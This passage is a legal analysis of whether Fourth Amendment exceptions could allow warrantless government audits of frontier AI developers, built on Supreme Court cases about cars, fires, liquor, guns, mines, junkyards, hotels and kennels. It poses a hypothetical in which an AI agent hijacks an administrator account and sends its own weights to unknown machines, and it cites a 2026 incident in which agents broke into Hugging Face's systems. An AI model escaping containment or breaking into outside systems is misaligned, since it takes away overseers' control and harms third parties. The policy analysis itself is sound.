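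In *United States v. Chadwick*, the government argued that the reasoning behind car searches should also cover luggage, though it did not claim that the search of the footlocker was a car search. The U.S. Supreme Court compared luggage with cars. The contents of luggage are not open to public view, except at a border or as a condition of travelling with a public carrier. Officials do not inspect luggage regularly. People use cars for transport, but use luggage to hold their personal belongings. The footlocker was movable, but the agents had it under their control, so nobody could have removed it before a judge considered a warrant.

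A court could put the same questions about frontier AI. The answers differ for a training run and a released model.

| Feature | Vehicle | Training run | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | States register cars and license drivers | Developers publish safety documents but need no licence to start | No statute requires a licence, though officials have leverage over releases |
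| Use of public space | Travels on public roads | Takes place on private property | Acts on websites and services that other people run |
| Visibility | Anyone can see the outside and much of the cabin | Outsiders can see the building and its power supply | Outsiders can see answers and actions, but not weights or logs |
| Routine contact with officials | Traffic stops, inspections, towing | Rare, and mostly by invitation | Some voluntary testing |
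| Mobility | Can leave at once, with the evidence inside | Chips stay put, but files can move | Anyone with access can copy it |
| Fixed premises | None | A building connected to the grid | Runs in similar buildings |

### Licences, roads and official contact

Registration is the easiest feature of vehicle regulation to reproduce for AI, but it gives the least support for warrantless audits, since counties also record who owns each house and police generally still need a warrant to search one. The executive order, which is no longer in force, came closest to creating a federal register of large AI projects. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

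Rahman discusses a proposal to give chips something like a number plate. Owners would report whenever they acquired, transferred or retired a chip, and the chip would help to prove its location. A server at a known place would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Existing chips lack this feature. Even if manufacturers added it, officials would learn only who owned a chip and where it was, which is roughly what they can learn about a car from its number plate. They would still need separate authority to look at what the chip was computing.

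The comparison with public roads fits training poorly. In *Carney*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the vehicle exception had historically depended on ready mobility and a setting which objectively indicates that someone is using the vehicle for transport. A model in training resembles a car still in the factory, and police cannot search a car factory under that exception just because the cars will eventually travel on public roads. Clauses (a) to (c) of the sample power all concern this earlier stage.

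A released model fits the vehicle comparison better than a training run does. If an AI agent visits a government website, officials can record what it does there, just as they can watch a car go past. But that does not expose the model's weights or other users' conversations. A developer that guards its servers and encrypts its files also shows that it expects the contents to stay private, as the owners of the double-locked footlocker did.

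Routine contact is the hardest feature for the government to establish, because developers have mostly dealt with federal testers by agreement. Rahman cites arms control as a precedent for inspecting AI sites at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. This is good evidence that such inspections can work at secretive sites, but little evidence of what a private company expects, because the two governments had agreed to them in a treaty.

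Even regular testing before release might not be enough to justify warrantless audits during training. Officials may search luggage at the border, but it is still protected from warrantless searches elsewhere. Similarly, a developer that submits each model for testing expects an examination at that point, but not necessarily an inspector in its data centre during a training run.

### How quickly weights can move, and how slowly a run does

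Mobility gives the government its best argument, and some arithmetic shows how far it goes. The figures here are illustrative. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its weights occupy 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

copying time = (2 × 10^12 × 8) / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

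The copying time depends heavily on the connection. At 400 gigabits a second, a speed found inside large data centres, the copy would take 40 seconds. At 57 megabits a second, which Rahman gives as the average American upload speed, it would take more than three days.

Now take a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

run length = 10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

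Real training runs last for similar periods. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips over 54 days, according to Rahman. A developer could pause a run, send the saved state elsewhere and resume, but it would need another huge cluster to be available, and the original building, chips and electricity meter would remain in place.

A data centre is plainly a building under the distinction *Carroll* drew between vehicles and buildings. It cannot be driven away, and it is connected to utilities, which *Carney* listed as a possible sign that a motor home is serving as a residence. The files inside it can be moved, but so can the papers in an office, and the Court has never treated an office as a vehicle for that reason.

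Copying a model also differs from driving a car away. The car takes the evidence with it, but the original model stays where an inspector can still examine it. The 27 minutes therefore measure how quickly a model can spread. Evidence disappears through deletion, which can be much faster. A search is a poor remedy for either problem, because disconnecting the machines would stop the copying and securing the files would stop the deletion.

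The vehicle exception would apply literally in one situation, when an employee puts drives containing stolen weights in a van. According to *Special Problem*, a treatise section on containers in cars, police who have probable cause to believe that a container in a car holds evidence may search the car for it and open it without a warrant. To open the same container outside a vehicle, they generally need a warrant, consent, an emergency or a lawful arrest. The vehicle rule would let police seize the drives. It is less certain that they could also read the files without a warrant, because the Court has been reluctant to apply rules about physical objects to digital data.

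### Which clauses mobility helps

The risk of deletion does not support clause (a), because the building cannot be moved. It gives some support to clauses (b), (c) and (d). A developer could alter or erase its training records (b), and it could delete an unreleased model or substitute a safer version before the test (c). A company might also routinely erase old conversations (d).

In each case the agency can usually prevent the loss without searching anything. It could order the developer to preserve named records, such as saved copies of the model or logs from a particular period, then ask a judge for permission to examine them. The order could also require a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so a tester could later detect a substitution.

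A preservation order avoids the choice in *Chambers v. Maroney* between searching a car at once and holding it until a judge can act. An owner can't drive a car while police are holding it, but a developer can keep using files it has promised not to delete, so preserving them intrudes much less than searching them. This makes *Chadwick* the closer case, because once the evidence is safe, its earlier mobility no longer excuses the lack of a warrant.

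A dishonest developer might ignore a preservation order, and an order covering deployment logs would keep users' private conversations in existence for longer than the company had intended. The agency should therefore limit the order to the logs it has reason to want. If it has specific evidence that a developer is about to destroy files, it can go further. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police kept a man out of his trailer so that he could not destroy hidden drugs, and the Supreme Court found this reasonable. In *United States v. Bradley*, a federal appeals court upheld the emergency seizure of a laptop without a warrant, partly because the manner and length of the seizure were reasonable. By the same reasoning, officials could briefly keep engineers away from their terminals while another official contacted a judge.

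In *Riley v. California* (2014), the government argued that police should be able to search an arrested person's phone immediately, because an accomplice might wipe it remotely or the phone might lock and encrypt its contents. The U.S. Supreme Court had seen little evidence that either happened often. It noted that officers could turn the phone off or put it in a cheap foil bag that blocks radio signals, and held that they generally needed a warrant to search the data.

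The government also proposed applying the rule from *Arizona v. Gant*, which lets police search a car when they reasonably believe it contains evidence of the crime for which they have arrested someone. The Court refused, because that rule rested on "circumstances unique to the vehicle context" and would put no practical limit on phone searches. It also rejected California's suggestion that police could look at any digital file with a paper equivalent. Both answers bear on clause (d), since a log archive holds far more than a glove compartment. They count for less against clause (b), because the Court was worried about records of a person's whole private life, which a table of chip usage does not reveal.

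Training runs that use some newer methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites of a hidden network at the same time. That is a good reason to inspect without warning, but the agency chooses the day of the visit, so it can get the warrants beforehand.

### If a court accepted the whole analogy

Even if a court held that a data centre running a frontier model is like a car, the sample power would still not justify routine audits. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), Justice Stewart wrote, "Automobile or no automobile, there must be probable cause for the search." A project that passes 10^26 operations is large, but its size is not evidence of a crime.

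Congress could not solve this by passing a statute that grants the power. The officers in *Almeida-Sanchez* had such a statute, and the government reported that patrols had caught 195 people on that road in a year. The Court said that no Act of Congress can authorise a violation of the Constitution, and that the seriousness of the law enforcement problem did not justify the search.

The analogy would help an inspector who already had good evidence. Suppose federal law made it a crime to lie about the size of a training run, and a developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. An engineer then gives the agency internal records showing 3 × 10^26, and the site's electricity use supports the higher figure. Under an extended vehicle exception, the inspector could enter at once and search for evidence of the false report without asking a judge. The search could go only as far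 as a judge could have authorised, so it could cover job logs and saved models but probably not customers' conversations.

The government would gain less from this than it might seem, because a judge would very likely have issued a warrant on evidence that strong. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a U.S. Supreme Court case about drunk driving, Chief Justice Roberts reported that some judges had issued warrants in as little as five minutes, and that officers in one Kansas county had received them by email in under 15. Those applications were simple, and one to search a data centre would take longer to write and read, but the developer has no reason to start deleting files until it learns that the agency is coming.

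Extending the vehicle exception to AI would free the government from having to show urgency. A footnote in *McNeely* explains that the exception applies categorically, so a court does not ask whether an emergency existed in the particular case. Inspectors would not need a warrant even when the developer had preserved every file and a judge was available by telephone. That is a strong reason for a court to refuse the extension, especially since another exception already covers real emergencies.

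### Real emergencies

The exigent circumstances rule lets officials search without a warrant when they urgently need to act and have "no time to secure a warrant". The U.S. Supreme Court used that phrase in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which is probably the best guide to an AI emergency because it concerned a dangerous event at a business and the investigation that followed.

A fire broke out in a furniture store shortly before midnight on 21 January 1970. The fire chief arrived at about 2 a.m. and examined two containers of flammable liquid found inside. A detective took photographs until smoke and steam forced him to stop. Everyone left by 4 a.m., but officials returned at 8 and 9 and removed pieces of burnt carpet and stair. Investigators made further visits on 26 and 29 January and 16 February. Nobody obtained a warrant or consent for any of the entries. The Court upheld the entries on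 the night of the fire and treated the morning visits as a continuation of them, but it held that the later visits were unlawful.

The AI equivalent would be a containment failure, in which a model gets out of the computing environment its developer meant to keep it in. Suppose that at 2 a.m. an AI agent takes over an administrator's account and starts sending the 2 terabytes of weights from the earlier example to unknown machines. The cloud provider reports this to the government, and the developer's night staff cannot stop the transfer. No court has ruled on such a case, but *Tyler* suggests the following answers.

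| What officials did or might do in *Tyler* | Equivalent in the AI example | Do they need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter to put out the fire | Enter to disconnect the machines | No |
| Stay for a reasonable time to look for the cause | Save the records that show how the agent got out | No |
| Return in the morning because smoke had interrupted the work | Return in the morning because engineers had to make the system safe first | Probably not |
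| Return days or weeks later to find the cause | Inspect the site the following month | Yes, an administrative warrant |
| Search for evidence to use in a prosecution | Search for proof that an employee helped the agent | Yes, based on probable cause |

Officials would still need facts about this event. In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Case v. Montana* that police need no warrant to enter a home when they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a person inside needs urgent help. The decision was unanimous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Case v. Montana*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS applies emergency aid exception to warrant requirement without further gloss* (2026) explains that the justices rejected probable cause as the test for such an entry. That could help officials who know that a model is escaping but have no reason to suspect a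 crime. But *Case* is about danger to a person inside the building, and an escaping model mainly threatens people elsewhere, so the fire cases are a closer match.

General fear of AI would not be enough to excuse the lack of a warrant. In *McNeely*, an officer stopped a truck and had the driver's blood taken about 27 minutes later, without trying to get a warrant. Copying the weights in the example takes the same amount of time. Missouri argued that every drunk-driving case is an emergency because the body steadily destroys the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and required courts to look at the facts of each case. Four justices noted that drunk driving had killed 9,878 people in 2011, but concluded that even an interest that important did not excuse the state from showing that getting a warrant was impractical.

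Those facts include whether somebody could have contacted a judge in the meantime. The Court pointed out that one officer can apply for a warrant while another drives the suspect to hospital. If an agency's engineers need an hour to reach a data centre, its lawyers can telephone a magistrate during that hour. Asking the cloud provider to cut the connection would be quicker and might make entry unnecessary. If testers find a worrying ability on the third day of a 29-day run, with no sign that the model is escaping or that anyone is about to release it, the agency probably has plenty of time to get a warrant.

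Congress could authorise officials to enter a data centre during a containment failure, but it should not assume the same power covers the inquiry afterwards. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the state asked the U.S. Supreme Court to exempt all administrative investigations into the causes of fires from the warrant requirement, and the Court declined.

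## Deciding whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry

A routine audit starts without suspicion of any particular site, so the sample power has to rest on the rule for closely regulated businesses. A court applying that rule first asks whether the trade is closely regulated. If it is, the court then asks whether the inspection scheme meets the three conditions in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

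Few industries have passed the first stage. In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about hotels, Justice Sotomayor counted four that the Court had recognized as closely regulated in the previous 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. The Court's reasons varied from industry to industry, which matters for one as young as frontier AI.

### Liquor and guns

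A federal alcohol-tax agent who was a guest at a New York caterer's party noticed a possible tax offence. Agents came back during a later party, looked round the cellar without the manager's consent, and asked someone to open a locked liquor store. When the company's president asked whether they had a warrant, they said they didn't need one. They then broke the lock and took bottles they apparently suspected the caterer of refilling.

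Justice Douglas (1970), in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States*, agreed that Congress has broad power to design inspections of the liquor trade. The government had relied on the history of such inspections. An English law of 1660 let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts passed a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress let federal officers inspect distilleries and importers' premises without a warrant. It is hard to argue that the Amendment's drafters thought such inspections unreasonable.

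The caterer still won. Congress had set a $500 penalty for refusing to admit an inspector, and Douglas concluded that it had not also authorised agents to break in. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, observed that $500 was the price of four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer with a large illegal stock would simply pay it. Douglas added that if Congress authorises inspections without setting rules for how inspectors carry them out, the ordinary restrictions of the Fourth Amendment apply. The sample power lets an inspector enter a data centre but sets no rule for what happens if the guard refuses, so it could fail under *Colonnade* even if frontier AI were as closely regulated as liquor.

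Gun dealing lacked liquor's long history of inspection, but in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), Justice White, writing for the Court, upheld a warrantless search of a gun dealer's premises. A policeman and a Treasury agent had asked to see the locked gun room of a pawnshop operator who had a federal licence to deal in sporting weapons. When the operator asked about a warrant, the agent replied that the law authorised the inspection. The operator unlocked the door, and inside were two sawn-off rifles that he had no licence to possess. The inspection power came from the Gun Control Act of 1968, which was less than four years old when the Court ruled.

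White gave two reasons. The first was that gun inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to deter violations, whereas the building defects in *See v. Seattle* were hard to hide or repair quickly. The second was that a dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect the business. The government also sent every licensee an updated copy of the rules each year, so in the Supreme Court's view the dealer was "not left to wonder about the purposes of the inspector". This answered the concern in *Camara* that a tenant could not know how far an inspector was allowed to go.

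### Why ordinary workplaces failed

Congress had also let federal safety inspectors search the work areas of nearly every business in the country. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an inspector asked to search the nonpublic areas of an electrical and plumbing firm, though he said nobody had complained about it. The manager refused to let him in without a warrant, and the Court sided with the firm.

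In *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeal about dog kennels, Judge Hartz (2024) reviews the Supreme Court's reasoning. The government had argued that businesses trading across state lines had long been subject to federal rules on minimum wages and maximum hours. The Court replied that those rules had never been nearly as specific or pervasive as the new safety regime. It described the liquor and gun cases as responses to "relatively unique circumstances", in trades where government oversight had such a history that an owner could not reasonably expect privacy "over the stock of such an enterprise". The safety statute also gave inspectors almost unlimited freedom to choose which firms to visit and when.

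Three justices dissented. According to Justia, they would have required inspections to be reasonable but not to have a warrant, and they argued that issuing warrants on less than ordinary probable cause diluted the constitutional standard.

Under *Barlow's*, the employment, tax, privacy and building laws that frontier AI developers already follow do not justify warrantless audits. Most companies of their size follow the same kinds of laws, so these laws do not set frontier AI apart, however many there are.

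### Mines and junkyards

Three years later the Court allowed a more modern kind of scheme. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a federal inspector returned to a company's stone quarries to check whether it had corrected earlier violations, and the company's president demanded a warrant. The mine-safety statute required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and forbade advance notice. Inspectors could not force their way in. If a company refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, as it did here.

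The company pointed out that quarries had come under federal regulation only in 1966. Hartz recounts the Court's answer, which is probably the most useful passage in these cases for a supporter of AI audits. The Court said that the age of a regulatory scheme is often important, but that making it the only test would produce "absurd results", because the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. The deciding factor is ultimately how pervasive and regular the regulation is.

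In *Burger*, police asked Burger, the owner of a New York junkyard, for his licence to dismantle vehicles and his record of the cars and parts on the site. He had neither. The police copied down identification numbers and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The state's fairly simple scheme required an operator to obtain a licence, keep records of what came in and went out, show those records on request, and mark a registration number on the premises, the business's documents and the parts it handled.

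The statute was less than ten years old at the time of the search, and its inspection clause had been in force for only three years. The Court did not see this as a problem, because car dismantling was a new branch of an old trade. New York and Brooklyn had allowed warrantless inspections of junk shops for at least 140 years, and 38 other states had similar laws.

### The hotel registers in Patel

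Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room, rate and payment method, and to keep the records for 90 days. Guests who paid in cash, came without a reservation or took a room for under 12 hours had to show photo identification. An ordinance required hotels to show these records to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued in 2003. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, they were challenging the ordinance itself rather than any particular inspection.

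The hotel operators won 5–4. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion held that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they are penalized for refusing it. The city argued in the alternative that hotels are a closely regulated industry, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument for three reasons.

The Court first found that, unlike in the four accepted trades, "nothing inherent in the operation of hotels" created a clear and significant risk to the public. It noted in a footnote that criminals can misuse practically any business, not only hotels. It then found the rules for hotels too ordinary. Every business in Los Angeles needed a licence, and a requirement to change the sheets between guests gave an owner no reason to expect periodic inspections. If rules like these were enough, the Court said, it would be hard to think of a business that did not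 qualify. It cited a brief that Google had filed in the case on this point.

The third reason was historical. Massachusetts once required innkeepers to provide suitable lodging for travellers and hay for their horses, but a duty to serve the public is different from a duty to admit inspectors. Modern registers also contain card numbers and driving-licence details, unlike old inn registers. That point is a problem for clause (d) of the sample power, since a deployment log reveals far more about a customer than a hotel register does.

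Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought hotels were plainly a closely regulated industry. He cited evidence that Massachusetts officers in 1788 could search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant, and noted that municipalities in at least 41 states had similar register laws. The rules for Los Angeles motels were more detailed than the junkyard rules in *Burger*. He also thought the short list of four trades was uninformative, because the Court chooses its cases and had previously denied that status to only one industry, in *Barlow's*.

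Scalia's main objection was to the majority's emphasis on danger. He wrote that officials may search these businesses because of what people expect when they enter the trade, not because of the risk of harm. This is a persuasive reading of the older cases, since *Barlow's* is about owners' expectations and a caterer's wine cellar is not obviously hazardous. But the majority's view is the law, and its emphasis on danger gives the government its best argument for including frontier AI. Although Scalia would have let more industries into the exception, frontier AI would do badly on his test because developers have had little reason to expect inspectors.

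Taken together, the six decisions show that the age of a scheme is a poor guide to the result.

| Business | Age of the rules | What mattered most | Closely regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor dealers (1970) | Centuries | Inspections older than the Fourth Amendment | Yes |
| Gun dealers (1972) | Under 4 years | A licence, yearly notice, and the need for surprise | Yes |
| Workplaces in general (1978) | About 7 years | The law covered almost everyone | No |
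| Stone quarries (1981) | 15 years | Danger, and inspections at set intervals | Yes |
| Car junkyards (1987) | Under 10 years | A branch of a trade inspected for 140 years | Yes |
| Hotels (2015) | 116 years, by Justice Alito's count | No inherent danger, and mostly general rules | No |

### How lower courts widened the list

Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, have been more willing than the Supreme Court to find an industry closely regulated. Scalia listed rulings that covered pharmacies, massage parlours, commercial fishing, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. All of them came before *Patel*, and some might not survive it, since a barbershop, for example, is hardly more dangerous than the hotels in that case.

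Since then the federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. Hartz reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. The Eighth Circuit still allowed inspections of a rancher's dump truck, reasoning that an overweight truck is a hazard whether its owner works for hire or for his own ranch. A developer would gain little from this disagreement, because the case for treating frontier AI as closely regulated is stronger on danger than on any other factor.

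Courts also disagree about how broadly to define an industry. The Fifth Circuit struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers. The government had argued that fishing is closely regulated, but the court looked at charter boats alone, because federal law treated them separately and they took a tiny share of the catch. In *Dewey*, by contrast, the Supreme Court did not accept newer regulation as sufficient reason to separate quarries from other mines.

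### The Kansas kennels

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas requires a licence to board or train four or more dogs or cats for a fee. Accepting a licence automatically counted as consent to routine inspections, and the law forbade inspectors to announce them in advance. If nobody let the inspector in within 30 minutes, the operator owed $200. The couple sued, and a district judge dismissed the case.

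The Tenth Circuit revived it in June 2024. Hartz drew four factors from the Supreme Court's cases:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way;
- whether the industry would threaten the public if nobody regulated it.

These four factors all help show whether owners "cannot help but be aware" that officials will inspect them periodically for particular purposes. Notice to owners is therefore more the question these factors help answer than a fifth factor.

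Kansas wanted the court to consider pet businesses as a whole. Hartz considered only boarding and training kennels, because their customers own the dogs and will notice if someone mistreats them. Thirty-three years of inspections counted for little against the 140 years in *Burger*. The detailed rules helped Kansas. But of the 34 states that regulated pet businesses, only 20 covered these kennels, and only nine of those allowed unannounced warrantless inspections beyond a first licensing visit or a response to a complaint. The lawsuit also alleged that dog training is not dangerous. The court had to accept that allegation at that stage, so it sent the case back for evidence.

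The kennel owners won again after a trial in May 2025. Judge Vratil's decision of 11 June, reproduced in animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), held that boarding and training kennels are not closely regulated. The state's animal health commissioner had conceded that running one is not inherently dangerous. When Kansas first proposed regulating boarding kennels, the state's attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had opposed it because nobody had shown a need. Vratil permanently barred routine surprise inspections without a warrant, and also barred the state from making licence renewal depend on consent to them.

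Under her order, Kansas may still inspect a kennel before granting its first licence, respond to a complaint, or use an administrative warrant. The owners did not challenge the first licensing inspection, so the case does not decide whether it is constitutional. Even so, the order suggests that part (c) of the sample power, testing an unreleased model, would be easier to defend as a one-off condition of release than as a right to return at will.

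The appeal also weakens an argument that looked promising for developers. Johnson and Hoyt relied on the physical-intrusion rule in *United States v. Jones*, arguing that an exception based on reduced privacy could not excuse an intrusion on property. Hartz replied that these inspections have always been searches, and that the exception makes them reasonable. Nothing in *Patel*, decided three years after *Jones*, suggested that *Jones* had changed this. At least in the Tenth Circuit, then, a developer who proves that an inspector trespassed has shown that a search occurred, but the exception can still make that search reasonable.

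### Which industry a court would be judging

No court has applied the four factors to an AI developer, so the conclusions from here on are inferences. A judge would first have to define the industry. "Artificial intelligence" is far too broad, since it would include a hospital that uses software to read X-rays. The charter-boat and kennel cases both support a narrow definition.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations would be workable, because it covers few companies and measures something related to the risk. Anthropic instead proposes covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Such financial limits would exclude universities and small firms, and would make the law easier to distinguish from the one in *Barlow's*, which reached almost every employer.

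Neither definition covers the cloud provider that owns the building. The provider also rents machines to banks and retailers, and renting them to a frontier developer does not obviously make it part of the AI industry. Clause (a), on entry, is therefore weaker at a shared site than at one the developer owns.

The rule also covers only part of what a qualifying business holds. The owner loses privacy "over the stock", and in the trades accepted as closely regulated, inspectors examined bottles, guns, quarries, car parts and related records. The closest equivalents at an AI developer are compute records and the model itself. Deployment logs mostly concern users, who never entered a regulated trade, so clause (d) would need a separate justification even if frontier AI qualified as closely regulated.

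### History, rules and notice

The history of frontier AI regulation weakens the government's case. The executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted only 15 months and gave nobody a right to inspect. For Hartz, the relevant history is one of warrantless inspections, and frontier AI has no such history.

Under *Dewey*, a new and dangerous industry can count as closely regulated despite a short history of regulation. In the kennel trial, Kansas argued that kennels were an emerging industry because their numbers were growing, but Vratil answered that they would have to have been new in 1991, when the state began to regulate them. That test helps the government, because frontier AI would probably pass it if Congress acted soon. If Congress waited twenty years, developers could argue that they had long operated without inspectors, much as the kennel owners did.

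The content of the rules is a bigger problem. The state laws on frontier AI mostly make developers publish documents and report serious incidents. They do not prescribe how to train a model, contain it during tests or keep records of a run. A Kansas kennel inspector, by contrast, worked from a 37-item checklist that went down to whether the bedding was in a waterproof container. The junkyard scheme in *Burger* shows that the rules need not be numerous, but an inspector had something definite to check under each of them.

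Laws in other jurisdictions add little support for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. There were 38 similar state laws in *Burger* and nine in the kennel case. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is Illinois's law on private audits.

Supporters of the sample power might reply that Washington already licenses frontier models in practice, and that any developer should expect official interest after the export-control order against Anthropic. But the White House has undermined this argument by keeping its testing framework secret, whereas the gun dealer in *Biswell* received a copy of the rules every year. Secret rules can make a company nervous about officials without telling it what they may inspect, when or why. Informal pressure at the point of release is also little guide to whether officials may enter a data centre halfway through a training run.

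### How dangerous frontier AI is

Danger is the government's strongest factor, and much of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic warns of four catastrophic risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape their developers' control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It reports that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. A lawyer defending AI audits could quote the industry's own warnings that its products could be catastrophic, whereas Kansas had to concede that dog training is safe.

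A judge might discount some of this, because warnings about a product's power can double as advertising, and a developer that supports regulation does not speak for one that opposes it. Evidence of actual events would be more persuasive, and the best example is the 2026 containment failure in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It shows an AI system doing harm outside its developer's premises before release, the stage that clauses (a) to (c) all deal with. But it is weaker as evidence because the only external investigators had narrow access, so outsiders know little about it.

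Developers would cite the footnote in *Patel* and argue that a terrorist may misuse a chatbot just as a trafficker may misuse a motel, but that neither business is dangerous in itself. This has some force for biological and cyber risks, which often depend on a malicious customer. But gun dealers are closely regulated even though guns do most of their harm in the hands of customers, and junkyards qualified because they were the main market for stolen cars. Criminals can also find a room in many places, whereas a frontier model might give them expert help that is hard to get elsewhere, which is closer to what a gun dealer sells.

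Loss of control is a hazard of operating the technology, like a collapse in a mine, and can occur without a malicious customer. Anthropic concedes that plans for handling it are less developed than those for biological and cyber risks, and says people still need to build ways to contain or shut down AI systems that are out of control. A court that took this evidence seriously would probably find that frontier AI poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", the phrase in *Patel*.

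Even so, the industry would probably not qualify at present. In *Dewey*, the Court excused the quarries' short history of regulation because quarrying was dangerous, but the quarries were already under a statute with detailed safety standards and a fixed number of inspections. The Court's example of nuclear power is similar, since nobody may run a reactor without a federal licence. The danger of frontier AI gives Congress a good reason to regulate it closely, but danger alone does not make an industry closely regulated.

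### Whether Congress could create the exception by regulating first

If frontier AI is too lightly regulated to qualify, Congress could regulate it more. Justice Stewart's dissent in *Dewey* objected to letting the government reduce a constitutional right by its own efforts in this way. He complained that *Barlow's* had stopped Congress from avoiding the Fourth Amendment for all businesses at once, but Congress could now avoid it one industry at a time.

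The cases give Congress considerable support, because the Court did not require a long tradition of inspection. The inspection power in *Biswell* was less than four years old, and the one in *Burger* was three years old at the time of the search. In *Dewey* the Court went further and presumed that Congress had found quarrying dangerous because it included quarries in a statute about dangerous work. Congress could probably make a similar finding about large training runs and support it with better evidence.

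*Barlow's* and *Patel* limit when regulation can justify warrantless inspections. Justia's annotation summarizes *Barlow's* as holding that a legislature may not extend regulation and then follow it with warrantless inspections. Taken literally, that summary is hard to reconcile with *Biswell*, where Congress did roughly that. A narrower reading fits both *Barlow's* and *Biswell*. Congress may do this for a distinct and hazardous trade, but not for the economy at large.

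In *Patel*, Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles "wisely refrains" from arguing that the register ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Hartz takes this to mean that a court must ignore the disputed inspection clause when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, since the clause would otherwise justify itself. He also quotes the Third Circuit, which doubted that the government could create a reduced expectation of privacy simply by ordering inspections, particularly in an industry much older than the rule.

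A drafter can therefore test a statute by striking out the inspection clause and checking whether the remaining rules would lead an owner to expect inspectors. Without its inspection clause, the gun statute still required dealers to hold a licence, and the mine statute still contained safety standards that somebody would have to check on site. The sample power does very badly on this test because it consists entirely of inspection clauses, so a court that ignores them has no other rules to consider.

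The bills in Congress would give a court more reason to call the industry closely regulated, though to different degrees. The SAFE AI draft would still contain government standards for models, and the MONITOR Act would still require a licence. The revised FRONTIER Act would give a court much less reason because it has no binding safety standards.

The test remains partly circular because Congress writes the other rules too. A determined legislature could add a few dozen requirements mainly to make the inspections look natural. Considering danger provides a partial check, because Congress cannot make barbershops hazardous by passing a statute, but *Dewey*'s deference to congressional findings weakens that check. Scalia's approach would remove that check. If only owners' expectations matter, and regulation shapes those expectations, a legislature could go far toward justifying warrantless inspections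 of any trade by regulating it.

Frontier AI is better placed than most industries to overcome the objection, because the reasons to regulate it have nothing to do with making searches easier. Congress would still have to impose real duties and give developers time to learn what inspectors will check. It could not treat a licence as consent to inspection, as Kansas tried to do. Vratil held that because the warrantless inspections were unconstitutional, the state could not make kennel owners agree to them in return for a licence.

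### The comparison with aviation

Amodei compares oversight of frontier AI with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines. The comparison works well as a model for legislation. An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets published safety standards before passengers fly in it, and airlines know that federal inspectors will check their planes and maintenance records. An AI developer under a similar regime could hardly claim that an inspection was unexpected. Aviation also came under close federal supervision when it was a young, hazardous technology.

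The comparison to aviation helps much less in defending a search today. Aviation is not among the four industries that the Supreme Court has accepted as closely regulated, so the comparison gives the government no binding precedent. More importantly, airlines expect inspectors because they operate under federal certificates and standards. Frontier developers have no federal equivalent of either, and a government lawyer who argued that AI should have its own FAA would be conceding this.

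The comparison also supports clause (c) of the sample power best, because certifying an aircraft design before it carries passengers is close to testing a model before release. Maintenance records are a fair match for the training records in clause (b). The comparison doesn't support clause (d), because an inspector can establish that an aircraft is safe without reading passengers' private correspondence.

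## Checking an inspection scheme against the Burger conditions

Even if Congress had given frontier developers detailed duties and a court accepted that they had become a closely regulated industry, the government would still have to defend the inspections themselves. A court would test them against the three conditions in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a U.S. Supreme Court case about junkyard inspections. The sample power would probably fail two of them.

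### The junkyard inspection

At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes officers from the city police's Auto Crimes Division entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. The U.S. Supreme Court described it as an open lot with no buildings, surrounded by a high metal fence. The officers apparently worked from a list of such businesses that detectives had compiled, but it was never clear why they chose Burger's that day. He admitted that he lacked the required papers and did not object when the officers said they would look around.

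New York's highest court threw out the evidence because it thought the statute let police search purely for signs of crime. Justice Blackmun, writing for six justices, reversed that decision. A warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable, he held, if it meets three conditions:

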